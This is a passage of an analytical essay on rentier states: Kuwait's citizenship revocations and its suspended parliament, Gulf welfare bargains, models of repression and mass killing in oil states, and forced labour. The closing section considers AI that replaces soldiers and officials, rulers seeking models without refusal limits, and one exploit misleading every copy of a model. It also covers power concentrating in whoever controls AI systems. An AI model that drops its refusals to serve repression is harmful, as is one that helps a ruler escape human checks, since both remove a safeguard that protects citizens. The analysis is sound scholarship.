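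Kuwait's parliament then affected the economy through a mechanism that Herb had described in *A Nation of Bureaucrats* (2009). In most countries, voters want companies to do well because companies employ them and pay taxes. In Kuwait, private companies employ mainly foreigners and pay little tax, while oil revenue pays citizens' salaries. A new hotel brings a Kuwaiti civil servant more traffic but neither a job nor a better-funded school. Members of parliament who represent him will push for higher state salaries and may well obstruct the hotel. In Dubai, the ruler and the leading merchant families own much of the land and many of the companies, so they profit from growth, and they had no parliament that could obstruct it.

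Dubai is an awkward comparison for Kuwait, though, because it never had much oil and needed other industries sooner. Abu Dhabi, which has most of the UAE's oil, is a fairer comparison. It also diversified, but later and with Dubai as a nearby example.

Cammett, Diwan and Leber (2019), in *Is Oil Wealth Good or Bad for Private Sector Development?*, offer a different account of when rulers tolerate private business. They assume that a ruler shares oil money with groups in proportion to the danger each group poses. Rich businessmen are dangerous because they could finance a rebellion. But where each citizen gets a lot of oil money, few people would risk joining a rebellion, and the businessmen would have more to lose from the fighting. They therefore predict that rulers will restrict business most in countries with a moderate amount of oil per person, such as Algeria and Iraq, and less in countries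 with very little or a great deal.

This would help explain why the Gulf has better property rights than Algeria. Cammett and colleagues acknowledge that they built their model to produce this result, so it shows how the mechanism could work but isn't evidence that it does. The model also can't explain the difference between Kuwait and the UAE, which both have a lot of oil. Herb's argument can, but because it compares only two countries, many other differences between them might also matter.

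Kuwait's parliament was good at defending citizens' share of the oil, but it was much less useful to everyone else. A Filipina maid, for example, could not vote, and voters who lived on oil money had little to gain from giving her the vote.

### The suspension of 2024

According to *Path Dependence and Critical Junctures*, Herb also thought that Kuwait's ruling family could not return to absolutism. Emir Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, who took power in December 2023, has now tried to return to it. He dissolved the assembly in February 2024. Voters elected a new one in April, but on 10 May he dissolved that too and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. He has since legislated by decree.

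Herb's own explanation suggests why this was possible. If the ruling family tolerated the assembly because of Iraq, it had much less reason to do so after American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003. But Kuwait has faced a foreign threat again since Iran began attacking it on 28 February 2026, and the emir has not brought the assembly back.

The threats may have been too different. Iraq denied that Kuwait had a right to exist, and in 1990 it drove out the ruling family, which then needed Kuwaitis to say they wanted the family back. Iranian missiles damaged power stations but left the government in control. Perhaps an outside threat helps citizens only when the ruler needs something from them to survive it. It is also too early to say Herb was wrong about absolutism, since the two earlier suspensions of the assembly each lasted more than four years.

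### Who gets a share of the oil

If a state distributes $30 billion a year among 1.5 million citizens, each receives $20,000. Admitting another 100,000 citizens cuts each share to $18,750. A state funded by taxes might recover the cost by taxing the newcomers' earnings. In a rentier state with a large foreign workforce, a foreign nurse who becomes a citizen does the same work as before but now also receives a citizen's benefits. Existing citizens therefore have a financial reason to keep others from gaining citizenship, and Gulf states rarely naturalise even people born there.

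Kuwait's nationality law of 1959 defined original citizens as people who had settled in the country before 1920 and stayed. Townspeople could prove this with title deeds and birth certificates, but many Bedouin could not, because they moved with their herds and kept few papers. Those who ended up with no nationality became known as the bidoon, from the Arabic word for "without".

Kuwait's government calls the bidoon illegal residents and maintains that they are hiding another nationality. Their number fell from 220,000 in 1991 to 85,000 in 2018, but Kuwait naturalised only 17,200 people between 1992 and 2018. Its delegation told a UN committee that others had gone home or sought asylum abroad. The bidoon have been exempt from health charges since 2011, and about 35,000 of their children are in education. But they depend on ministerial decisions for these services and can't claim them as citizens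 can.

Rulers have granted citizenship when they needed supporters. Kuwait's assembly has to confirm a new crown prince, and in the 1960s and 1970s Jaber al-Ali al-Sabah, who wanted the position, had large numbers of Bedouin registered as original citizens. Citing the political scientist Jill Crystal, New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* reports that the Bedouin share of voters rose from 21 per cent in 1963 to 45 per cent in 1975. Their descendants later became the core of the parliamentary opposition.

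### Taking citizenship away

In March 2024 Kuwait began withdrawing citizenship on a scale unprecedented in the Arab world. Counts of people affected differ, partly because the government stopped announcing figures regularly in September 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026).

- The news agency AFP added up official figures and got more than 37,000 people between August 2024 and late May 2025, as The New Arab's *UN rights office 'concerned' as Kuwaitis lose citizenship* reports. At least 26,000 were women.
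- The interior minister gave a number close to 50,000 in August 2025.
- The Newsroom Initiative, an independent group that tracks decrees in the official gazette, had counted 71,059 cases by 15 April 2026. That is 4.6 per cent of Kuwait's 1.545 million citizens.

Kuwait's government withdrew the citizenship of another 2,192 people in June, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026), and of at least 415 more in October, including a billionaire businessman. Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026) gives a cautious total of more than 50,000. A UN committee member mentioned around 70,000, but that figure may come from the same count of the gazette.

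Some reports estimate that 250,000 to 300,000 people have been affected, up to one in five Kuwaitis. This estimate includes the wives, children and grandchildren who got their nationality through someone on the lists. New Lines Magazine got it from an anonymous academic. Later sources agreed with him, but nobody seems to have published a count. The decrees extend to dependants, so the true number could be well above 71,000.

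Kuwaiti law allows the government to revoke citizenship for fraud or false statements, for unauthorised dual nationality, and for acts against the "supreme interests" of the state. Most of those affected by the revocation campaign had acquired their citizenship legally, according to New Lines Magazine, though the government describes the campaign mainly as a correction of forged files. The largest group are foreign women who had married Kuwaitis and given up their original nationality, as the law required. The Newsroom Initiative counted 31,703 of them in the two months to 8 February 2025 alone. DAWN's *A Crisis of Statelessness* reports that the government had abolished naturalisation by marriage and applied the change retroactively to 1987. In 2026 the government also took citizenship from 2,176 adults who had obtained it through Kuwaiti mothers, most of them born in Kuwait.

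People who lose their citizenship can also lose their passport, identity card, state job and access to public services. The delegation told the UN committee that those affected could keep working, drawing pensions and studying. Alsalem confirms that the government offered the women special residence and limited civil rights, but writes that it applied these measures only sporadically. The interior minister has said the women would regain their privileges only if their security files were clean. Middle East Eye reports that Kuwaiti officials told one woman of Saudi origin to recover her old nationality, but Saudi Arabia refused to help when she tried.

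Appeals offer little protection to people stripped of Kuwaiti nationality. A grievance committee had received more than 5,000 cases by May 2025, but it reports to the cabinet that made the decisions, according to *Citizens’ rights continue to deteriorate as government escalates stripping of nationality* by GCHR, a Gulf human rights group. In April 2026 a new law declared nationality decisions to be acts of sovereignty, which largely keeps them out of the courts. Amendments in July ended naturalisation but let Kuwaiti women who marry foreigners keep their own citizenship, according to ADHRB's *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026).

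The government has also withdrawn citizenship from opponents. GCHR's *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* (2026) describes a decree of 28 July that stripped six people of their nationality, five of them activists in exile. AlSaleh had already argued in *How Citizenship Informs Political Authority* (2018) that the rulers of Kuwait and Bahrain use citizenship to reward and punish. Revoking a troublesome citizen's nationality makes him a foreigner, whom a Gulf ruler can deport like any migrant.

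Saving money is a possible motive, and bne IntelliNews suggests that a government under financial strain wants fewer people to support. In the earlier illustration, removing 71,000 people would raise everyone else's share by about 5 per cent. But the savings are smaller if former citizens keep their pensions and jobs, as the government claims they do. The emir also complained about citizenship in his first speech to the assembly in December 2023, long before the war with Iran cut off Kuwait's oil exports.

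The emir's own explanation was about identity. In March 2025 he prayed for a Kuwait "clean and free of the impurities that have clung to it". Some Kuwaitis suspect a more practical aim: to weaken any future parliament. Under the amended law only citizens by origin can vote or stand for election, and the descendants of naturalised citizens will always count as naturalised. Both motives could be real. In either case, the emir never needed these people's taxes, and without an assembly he no longer needs their votes.

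Kuwaitis have protested very little. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers are generous when they fear organised revolt, which might explain why the government could take citizenship from so many women so quickly. The women had married into thousands of separate families and had no party or tribe of their own to defend them. If Eibl and Hertog are right, citizens who pose no threat can't rely on their rulers' generosity.

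### What the UAE's rulers want their citizens to be

The UAE's school reforms aim to change what citizens are like. This is hard to explain by rulers' desire for money and power, the main motive discussed so far.

*Bedouins into Bourgeois* (Jones, 2017) examines an attempt at social engineering by the UAE's rulers, who want citizens to start businesses, volunteer, love their country and depend less on the government, but take no interest in politics. Cutting citizens off the state payroll would be quicker but politically risky. According to CSIS's *Gulf Roundtable*, the rulers hope instead to raise a generation that no longer expects government jobs. They have reformed schools, changed the curriculum and surrounded young people with patriotic symbols.

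Jones tested the programme's effects with surveys and experiments. It made young Emiratis more patriotic, but it discouraged the enterprising attitudes it was supposed to encourage. She calls the result the "entitled patriot". This makes some sense, since students who hear every day that their nation is special and that its leaders love them may reasonably conclude that the nation owes them a good job.

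Why the rulers wanted such citizens is less obvious. In an earlier article, *Seeing Like an Autocrat* (2015), Jones drew on interviews with a ruling monarch and on jokes and stories she heard among the elite in private. She concluded that time spent in the West in their youth had given these rulers strong ideas about how modern, productive people behave, and that they were trying to make their own people more like that. They believed in the project despite its political risks.

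This is unusually direct evidence of a ruler's motives, and it counts against models in which rulers care only about staying in power. But a monarch talking to an American researcher has a reason to sound enlightened. The list of qualities also omits an interest in politics, which someone who sincerely wanted to copy what he had admired in the West might have included.

Qatar and the UAE both introduced national service for young men in 2014, and Kuwait brought it back in 2017. The UAE has about a million citizens, too few for a mass army, and Gulf forces have long hired foreigners. Some of the need was military, since Emirati soldiers fought in Yemen from 2015 and a single missile strike killed dozens of them that September. But CSIS's *National Service and the “Entitled Patriot”*, an interview with Jones, treats conscription as part of the wider effort to produce a new kind of citizen.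 A year in the army teaches discipline to young men who might otherwise wait for a job in a ministry. It also gives the ruler soldiers with a stake in the country, whom he can't hire abroad, although it trains citizens to use weapons.

### What citizens would give up

After oil prices fell in 2014, Gulf governments began to tax their citizens, or at least to give them less. The UAE ended fixed fuel prices in 2015. Saudi Arabia and the UAE introduced a 5 per cent value-added tax in 2018, and Saudi Arabia raised its rate to 15 per cent in 2020. The UAE has taxed company profits at 9 per cent since 2023. None of the four countries in the table taxes its citizens' salaries.

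Governments have been careful to put more of the burden of new taxes and fees on migrants than on citizens. Saudi Arabia set up cash payments for poorer and middle-income citizens shortly before its value-added tax began. When prices rose in January 2018, the king gave state employees an extra 1,000 riyals a month within days. Foreign workers pay the tax without such compensation, and since 2017 Saudi Arabia has also charged them a monthly fee for each family member they bring. In Kuwait most migrants now have to buy health insurance, at 100 dinars a year, to renew their visas.

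Gengler, Shockley and Ewers (2019), in *Refinancing the Rentier State*, ran two choice experiments in Qatar to find out which benefits citizens value most. They had Qataris choose between competing subsidies and between kinds of state spending, since almost everyone likes a subsidy when asked about it alone. They found that benefits open to every citizen mattered more for upholding the bargain between rulers and citizens than personal favours, which go mostly to the elite and the ruling family.

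These experiments suggest that a Gulf ruler who has to economise, and wants to satisfy most citizens, should cut favours to insiders before he cuts schools or hospitals. He may decide that the insiders matter more, because a citizen who ranks hospitals first in a survey may do nothing if they get worse, whereas a cousin who loses a contract might join a plot. The models of small ruling circles describe this problem.

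### Fear, planning, prestige or belief

Planning for the end of oil can't be the whole reason Gulf governments invest in their people, though it is the reason they usually give. Kuwait has about 100 billion barrels of proven reserves, enough to pump 2.6 million barrels a day for more than a century, though demand may fall long before that. More importantly, Dubai has already built an economy that depends little on oil, and foreigners do nearly all the work in it. A ruler who wanted only a new source of income could hire foreign workers without educating citizens. Planning for the end of oil better explains why he would like citizens to become less expensive.

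Fear of unrest explains more of the rulers' behaviour. It fits the extra spending of 2011, the cash payments that softened the effect of new taxes, and the reluctance to take citizens off the payroll. It also helps explain why citizens do better than migrants, who outnumber them in three of the four countries but whom the police can deport. However, a ruler who fears unrest could keep citizens content with salaries and cheap petrol, so fear gives him no obvious reason to want them to be enterprising.

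Gulf rulers' ideas about what a respectable modern country looks like seem to matter, and these are hard to separate from prestige. Foreign university campuses, famous museums and good literacy figures all impress visitors. But a ruler who mainly wants to impress foreigners may lose interest in whatever they can't see. He can also buy much of what impresses them without involving citizens, as Qatar did when it had migrants build the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup.

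Many Gulf rulers also appear to regard citizens as something like an extended family they have a duty to provide for. That could be a sturdier basis for welfare than money or fear, because citizens don't have to be useful or dangerous to benefit. But it protects only the people the ruler considers family. The emir who wants to return Kuwait to its "native people" may sincerely want to look after them, but he did not count the tens of thousands who lost their citizenship among them.

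Rulers' beliefs can also differ from one reign to the next. For three decades after the Iraqi invasion, Kuwait's emirs allowed more and more people to take part in politics, but a new emir then reversed much of this in about two years. A few of those who have lost their nationality hope the crown prince will restore it when he takes over.

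## Repression and mass killing when people are not a source of income

A ruler who lives on taxes loses money when he kills or imprisons taxpayers. If he has oil income, he may hardly notice the loss, and this could make violence more likely. Saddam Hussein's forces killed at least 50,000 Kurds in northern Iraq in 1988. Sudan had been exporting oil for only about four years when government-backed militias began attacking villages in Darfur in 2003. Kuwait's government, which is also rich in oil, has been far less violent. It has taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people but has not killed them.

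### What repression costs the treasury

DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A political economy of human rights*, treat repression as a tool that rulers use when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It helps a ruler get rid of opponents, but it may provoke more opposition later, and it immediately reduces tax revenue. People in prison earn less or nothing, and people who see the government abusing others may become less willing to pay taxes. Fuel revenue makes up for the lost taxes, though it doesn't remove the risk of later opposition, so DeMeritt and Young expect oil and gas states to repress more.

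In an invented example, five million workers each produce $4,000 a year and pay 20 per cent of it in tax, which brings in $4 billion. If the ruler jails 5,000 critics, he loses $4 million in tax. If the arrests also lead everyone else to pay 2 per cent less, he loses about another $80 million. If the tax rate were 2 per cent, the two losses would be only $400,000 and about $8 million.

Even in the country with high taxes, the direct loss is only a tenth of one per cent of revenue, which is too little to deter repression. Unless the violence is on an enormous scale, the argument therefore depends mostly on how the remaining taxpayers react. They might even pay more promptly, since a frightened population can be easier to tax.

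### How much more oil states repress

DeMeritt and Young used data on 141 countries from 1977 to 1999. Their main measure covers personal integrity rights, meaning freedom from killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment by the state. It scores each kind of abuse from 0 to 2 by how often it happens. On their version of the scale, a total of 0 means no reported abuse and 8 means frequent abuse of all four kinds.

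The study measured fuel wealth by whether fuel brought in more than a third of a country's export revenue and, separately, by the country's oil and gas rents per person. The model controlled for democracy, income, population, the ruler's insecurity, violent dissent, war, mountainous terrain and the previous year's abuse. The table gives the estimated percentage-point change in a country's chance of having each score.

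| Abuse score | Becoming a fuel exporter | Going from the lowest to the highest fuel rents per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.4 | −3.0 |
| 1 | −4.5 | −11.0 |
| 2 | −5.8 | −20.6 |
| 3 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| 4 | +6.2 | no clear effect |
| 5 | +2.8 | +17.2 |
| 6 | +1.0 | +11.9 |
| 7 | +0.4 | +8.0 |
| 8 | +0.1 | +3.7 |

Fuel exporters were about 10 percentage points more likely to score 4 or higher, but hardly more likely to get the worst scores. DeMeritt and Young suggest that rulers with oil hold back from extreme violence because it would provoke a more dangerous opposition later.

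The second column, which looks much more alarming, describes a country that is unlikely to exist. It raises fuel rents to the highest level in the data but keeps income per head at the average, whereas the countries with the highest rents per person were mostly small and very rich. Higher income was associated with less abuse in the same model, so the column leaves out any reduction in abuse that came from oil income. Herb made the same objection to studies of oil and democracy.

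The result for exporters is also more reliable than the result for rents. When DeMeritt and Young allowed for the generally high level of repression in the Middle East and North Africa, the result for exporters held for all three measures of abuse, while the result for rents stayed statistically significant for only one. Exporters also had more killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, whereas higher rents were clearly linked only to more killing and torture.

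These findings do not show that the prospect of losing taxes restrains other rulers. DeMeritt and Young did not measure how much revenue rulers lost through repression, and the figures would probably look much the same if oil simply paid for more policemen, as on Ross's repression path. Foreign aid could help to separate the two explanations, because it also replaces taxes. But the studies of aid, loans and investment that DeMeritt and Young cite disagree about whether such income increases or reduces repression. DeMeritt and Young suspect that outside money differs from oil income because the people who provide it can object to how the ruler behaves.

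They also point to the uprisings of 2011, when the governments of Egypt and Tunisia, which relied less on oil, used much less force than Libya's. Syria doesn't fit this pattern, because its government relied far less on oil than Libya's but went on to kill far more people. Eibl and Hertog, too, found that repression rose after threats to the regime in oil-poor countries as well as oil-rich ones.

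### Whether repression works better with oil

Oil may affect how well repression works as well as what a ruler loses by using it. In *Mass protests and the resource curse*, Girod, Stewart and Walters (2018) contrast Bahrain, where force ended the protests of 2011, with Egypt and Tunisia, where it caused a backlash that brought down the regime. They argue that the result depends on where an autocracy gets its income, because an oil-rich ruler can better withstand the criticism that follows a crackdown, at home and abroad.

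This would matter even to a ruler who doesn't mind losing taxes. In the earlier illustration, the ruler preferred welfare to repression until repression could halve his chance of overthrow. If Girod and colleagues are right, oil makes both options more attractive, since it pays for the welfare and makes the repression safer. But Bahrain is a difficult case to learn from because its neighbours sent troops.

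Oil states might also repress more or less than other states simply because they face more or less protest. *Buying Quiescence*, a study of 153 autocracies between 1971 and 2016, finds no link between resource rents and mass mobilisation for democracy. *Curving the Resource Curse* finds that resistance first rises with oil revenue and then falls. The two findings may be compatible, because a test for a straight-line relationship can miss such a curve. Both suggest that a modest oil income is not enough to keep people quiet.

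### When killing people would pay

Repression usually aims to frighten people into obedience, while mass killing reduces their number, which could benefit a ruler who would otherwise have to share revenue with them. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner modelled a ruler's decision to commit mass killing and tested the model in *Strategic Mass Killings* (2015), after setting out a simpler version in a 2010 working paper of the same name.

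The simpler model has two groups, which might differ in ethnicity, religion or class. One of them controls the government, and events go as follows:

1. The other group decides whether to rebel. If it does, both sides spend resources on fighting, and whichever spends more is more likely to win.
2. The group in power after the fighting decides how many members of the other group to kill or drive out. There is a limit beyond which foreign governments would step in.
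3. It divides tax revenue and resource rents between the groups. It has to give the losers a minimum share, which depends on how many of them are left.

The minimum share may come from a constitution, pressure by foreign donors or the losers' ability to rebel again. It equals *λ* times the losers' share of the population. If *λ* is 1, a losing group that makes up half the population gets half the revenue, and if *λ* is 0, it gets nothing.

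Killing or expelling *M* people therefore brings the winners a larger share of the rent but costs them taxes. For the winning group as a whole, it pays if

*λ* × *W* × *E* / (*N* × (*N* − *M*)) > (1 − *λ*) × *T*,

where *W* is the size of the winning group, *N* the population before the killing, *E* the rent and *T* the tax each person pays. The left side is the gain per victim, and the right side is the loss. The loss shrinks as *λ* rises because more of what the victims pay in tax would have gone back to their own group anyway.

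The table below uses invented numbers. Ten million people are split into two equal groups, and the winning group considers killing or expelling one million members of the other. Money is in millions of US dollars a year, except for tax per person.

| Rent | Tax per person, US$ | *λ* | Winners' revenue without killing | Winners' revenue with killing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 1,500 | 1,478 | −22 |
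| 4,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 3,750 | 3,811 | +61 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 0.2 | 4,500 | 4,464 | −36 |
| 4,000 | 300 | 0.5 | 5,250 | 5,211 | −39 |

Raising the rent from $1 billion to $4 billion makes the killing profitable. Even with the higher rent, it is unprofitable if the winners can leave the losers with very little, because they then gain little from reducing the number of losers. It is also unprofitable if each worker pays three times as much tax, perhaps because workers are more productive. In that case, only a larger massacre, of more than 3.3 million people, would be profitable.

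A government can gain from killing only if *λ* is greater than the share of its revenue that comes from taxes, so a government with no rent never gains. If taxes provide 80 per cent of revenue, the government would gain only if it had to share revenue almost in proportion to population, whereas at 10 per cent it could gain even if the losers' claims were weak.

The winners also kill either nobody or as many people as they can get away with, because each death makes the next one more profitable. Their share grows faster as the population shrinks. With a rent of $1.8 billion, a tax of $100 and a *λ* of 0.5, they would lose about $1 million by killing half a million people, break even at one million and gain $12.5 million at two million. A lower limit on what foreign governments will tolerate could therefore prevent a massacre altogether.

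Foreign governments often press a regime to share revenue fairly or to hold elections. In the model, this pressure acts through *λ* and makes war less intense, because a group that loses power gives up less. But it also gives the group in power more reason to reduce the number of people it must share with. Esteban and colleagues conclude that a credible threat to intervene against massacres is safer than pressure for fair sharing.

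They use Darfur as an example. Sudan's oil revenue was growing, its workers' productivity was low, and peace agreements in other parts of the country had raised expectations of elections. Foreign governments were plainly reluctant to send troops. Estimates of the dead range from 70,000 to 400,000, and around 1.8 million of the region's 6.5 million people had to leave their homes. All of this fits the model, though Sudan's government was also fighting rebels in Darfur and might have attacked the villages that supported them even without oil.

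### What the evidence on mass killing supports

Esteban and colleagues tested the predictions on countries and on individual ethnic groups, and report that both sets of results confirm the role of oil, gas and diamonds. Comparing ethnic groups is useful because it can show who becomes a victim, while many causes of violence in a country affect everyone in it. In the earlier version, they also found that autocracy no longer predicted mass killing once they allowed for some unmeasured differences and for the fact that killings tend to continue from one year to the next. Most previous studies had found autocracies more dangerous.

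The small number of cases limits what any such test can show. Esteban and colleagues count about 50 mass killings since the Second World War, in which between 12 and 25 million people died. Researchers have to use these cases to separate the effects of at least half a dozen factors, many of which tend to occur together.

Mass killings accompanied 50 of the 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000 but none of the 23 wars between states. Esteban and colleagues argue that this is because foreigners have no claim on the victor's budget, so killing them doesn't increase anyone's share. Guerrilla warfare may also explain the difference. Rebels often hide among civilians and depend on them for food, and governments that can't find the rebels may attack the civilians instead, even if there is no money to divide.

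The model also leaves out most of what makes a massacre hard to carry out. In it, each group acts as one, and the only drawback of killing is lost production. In reality, someone has to persuade thousands of soldiers or militiamen to kill, and some of them may refuse or change sides.

Rents are not necessary for mass killing. Rwanda had no oil, and its government depended heavily on coffee and foreign aid when extremists organised the genocide of 1994. Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, between 1975 and 1979, had even less outside income. The regime forced almost the whole population to work in the fields to produce rice, and caused the deaths of well over a million people through execution, hunger and exhaustion. It needed its people's labour more than almost any oil state does, but this did not protect them.

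### Labour that rulers take by force

The Congo Free State is an even older counterexample to the idea that a ruler treats people better when he needs them. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled it as a private possession from 1885 to 1908. Demand for rubber grew rapidly in the 1890s, after the invention of the pneumatic tyre. The Congo's rubber came from wild forest vines, and collecting it required a great deal of labour but hardly any machinery.

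Leopold granted large territories to private companies, including ABIR and Anversoise, and let them collect taxes in rubber from villagers. Armed sentries enforced the quotas. They held women hostage until the men returned with enough rubber, and they flogged, mutilated or killed people when a village fell short. Estimates of deaths in the whole colony run as high as ten million, about half the population, but nobody had taken a census, and many of the deaths were from disease and hunger.

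In *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), the economists Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero compared people from just inside the old borders of these two concessions with people from just outside. More than a century later, those from inside had less education, less wealth and worse health. Their village chiefs were less likely to have been elected and provided fewer public goods. This may be because the companies had worked through local chiefs and replaced those who would not cooperate. People from inside the concessions also trusted each other more, perhaps because they had relied on each other to survive.

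The Congo Free State reverses the tax argument, because a regime that needed people's labour had a reason to kill some of them. If a sentry killed one villager and a hundred frightened neighbours each collected 10 per cent more rubber, the company would lose one worker's output and gain that of ten. Violence against a workforce can raise revenue as long as the survivors have nowhere to go and the employer doesn't care about the village's condition in ten years. Leopold's agents had little reason to care, because they earned commissions on the rubber they delivered.

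### When need gives people bargaining power

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky, in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), modelled an employer who can spend money on force. He offers a worker a wage that depends on results. She can refuse and take her outside option, the best life available to her elsewhere. He can hire guards to make refusing worse for her, so she accepts a lower wage.

The employer in this model pays a wage only when the work succeeds. Suppose guards cost $15 per worker and let him cut the wage for a successful harvest from $60 to $20. If the harvest succeeds three times in four, he saves an average of $30 per worker, so the guards are worth hiring. If it succeeds only one time in four, he saves an average of $10, which is less than the guards cost. Because more effort makes success more likely, the employer gains more from force when he wants more effort from the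 worker.

A higher price for the product makes effort more valuable to the employer and so leads to more coercion. Better outside options for workers reduce coercion, because the employer has to pay more for effort, settles for less of it and so gains less from the guards. A shortage of workers may both raise the price of what they produce and bring them better offers elsewhere, so whether coercion rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

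Europe after the Black Death seems to show both outcomes. The plague killed at least a third of the population in the fourteenth century and made labour scarce almost everywhere. In England serfdom declined and wages rose, but in much of eastern Europe landlords later bound peasants to the land more tightly than before. Historians still disagree about why, but eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns for peasants to flee to.

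More recent evidence comes from nineteenth-century Britain, where employers could prosecute workers who left before their contracts ended. The economists Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found that employers prosecuted more workers when demand for labour rose and those workers could have earned more elsewhere. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties in 1875, wages rose more where prosecutions had been most common. Migrants in the UAE similarly earned more once they could change employers without permission.

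People whose labour is needed therefore have bargaining power mainly if they can refuse to work. They need somewhere else to go, such as another employer, a town or a foreign country, and a realistic chance of getting there. It also helps if they can organise a strike and if the employer can't easily replace them. Without any of this, employers who need more of their work may guard them more closely rather than treat them better.

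Skill probably gives workers some protection too, because a supervisor can count baskets of rubber more easily than he can check whether an engineer is doing her best. But the protection isn't complete, since the Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev did some of his work on a bomber as a prisoner of the secret police.

The freedom to leave is also only a partial substitute for being needed. The threat of emigration can restrain a ruler who depends on people's work or taxes, but one who needs neither may be glad to see them go. People could still escape such a ruler by emigrating, but the threat of leaving would not improve conditions for those who stay.

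### Why most oil autocracies do not kill on a large scale

Few oil autocracies have carried out killings like those in Darfur or northern Iraq. Most use prison, censorship and occasional torture, and several look after their citizens very well. Even in DeMeritt and Young's figures, fuel exporters are only a tenth of a percentage point more likely to have the worst score for abuse. DeMeritt and Young suggest that Saudi Arabia could afford to win people over with money because it had so much oil per citizen. China did not have that option in 1989, when its government killed protesters in Beijing despite depending on its people for revenue.

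The Gulf monarchies have most of the features that ought to make mass killing profitable. Their rents are huge, they collect little tax from citizens, and citizens have strong claims to a share of the rents. But most of them don't have two large groups competing for control of the state, and the ruling families have easier and safer ways to limit the number of people with a claim. Taking away someone's citizenship has much the same effect on the budget as killing them, and so does refusing to naturalise migrants.

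A low need for people is therefore at most one of several conditions for mass killing. The ruler must also regard some group as a threat or a rival, have enough men willing to kill its members, and expect that nobody will stop him. Bahrain comes closer to meeting these conditions than its neighbours, because a Sunni royal family rules a mostly Shia population that has repeatedly demanded more power. Even so, its security forces killed dozens of people in 2011, not tens of thousands. The government has since stripped hundreds of opponents of their nationality, and the opposition has long accused it of changing the balance between the two groups by giving citizenship to Sunni foreigners.

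## What carries over to a state that runs on AI

Oil can free a ruler from needing his people's taxes, and foreign workers can free him from needing most of their labour, but he still needs people who will carry out his orders. On 31 January 2011, with enormous crowds in the centre of Cairo, the Egyptian army announced that it would not use force against them. President Hosni Mubarak resigned eleven days later. No oil state has escaped the risk that its soldiers will refuse an order. Machines that did the work of soldiers, police and officials could remove that risk. The record of oil states is therefore a better guide to what happens when people lose their economic value than to what happens when a ruler no longer depends on people to carry out his orders.

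### Orders that soldiers and officials can refuse

Suppose a crackdown needs 50 commanders, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all 50 obey is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. If a single technician, equally likely to refuse, can carry out the same crackdown from a control room, the chance of obedience is 95 per cent. Real commanders watch each other, so they tend to obey together or refuse together, and a ruler can usually manage without a few of them. But he can't know beforehand whether they will obey, which makes him careful.

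AI could weaken this restraint long before it replaced everyone. If cameras and software let 1,000 police officers do the work of 20,000, a ruler could recruit all 1,000 from his own clan, as Equatorial Guinea's president already does for senior posts. He could then worry less about hurting the groups that the other 19,000 came from. Replacing civilian officials with AI could weaken the restraint in much the same way. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an AI system that stays under control doesn't build up a following, take bribes or object on grounds of conscience. Most countries would benefit from having fewer officials who build followings or take bribes, but they would also lose the officials who object.

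Machines might also refuse orders, because developers train AI models to turn down harmful requests. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) classes this as a technical problem with clear criteria for success. A ruler would want a system without such limits, and whether he could get one would depend on who supplied it. Copies of the same model also share the same faults, so a trick that misled one police drone might mislead all of them. A ruler with a machine army would probably face fewer refusals, but a worse disaster if something went wrong.

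### How each explanation would change

Labour-replacing AI would end the protection that citizens get from paying taxes. People without earnings pay no income tax that they could threaten to withhold, and improving their health would not raise revenue. In the earlier clinic example, though, the extra tax changed the decision only for medium-sized coalitions. The people with the most to lose may therefore live in autocracies that now depend on a large skilled workforce, such as China.

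Losing this motive would also affect violence. In Esteban and colleagues' model of mass killing, the only cost to the killers is lost taxes. But a ruler secure enough to give people nothing would gain nothing by killing them. One old reason for cruelty would also disappear, since nobody has to force villagers to collect rubber if a machine does it more cheaply.

The winning coalition would probably shrink. A ruler has to keep generals and senior officials loyal because they control the people under them. If AI did those people's work, he would depend instead on whoever maintains the systems, supplies the chips and holds the passwords. That might be a few dozen people, and each could be more dangerous than a general, who has to persuade his troops before he can use them in a coup. The ruler would have a strong reason to pay these few people well, but no additional reason to build clinics for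 everyone else. In a democracy, AI doesn't change how many votes a president needs, but it might make it easier for him to ignore the result of an election.

Organised threats from below would lose much of their force. People without jobs can't strike, and The Intelligence Curse argues that governments with advanced AI could spot nearly all serious threats in advance and that autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. Rebels can use cheap weapons too. The Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement far poorer than the Saudi state, killed at least 13 people in an attack on Riyadh's airport in October, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). But overthrowing the monarchy would be much harder than damaging an airport.

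Better information may matter as much as better weapons. Omanis kept their schools and clinics for fifty years partly because no sultan could be sure it was safe to cut them. A ruler who can read everyone's messages has a much better idea of how safe he is, so he no longer has to be generous as a precaution.

It would still be best to start with good institutions. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic avoided the harm. But a court's ruling has force because police and officials follow it. If machines carry out the government's orders, a ruling against the president works only if the court can lock him out of the system. Kulveit and colleagues add that laws which AI drafts and interprets could become too complex for citizens, or even politicians, to understand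 without asking an AI.

Citizenship would matter more than it does now. If machines did the work, an immigrant would only be one more person with a claim on the state's income. Citizens of any state that lived on AI income, including a democracy, would therefore have the same financial reason as Kuwaitis to keep others out.

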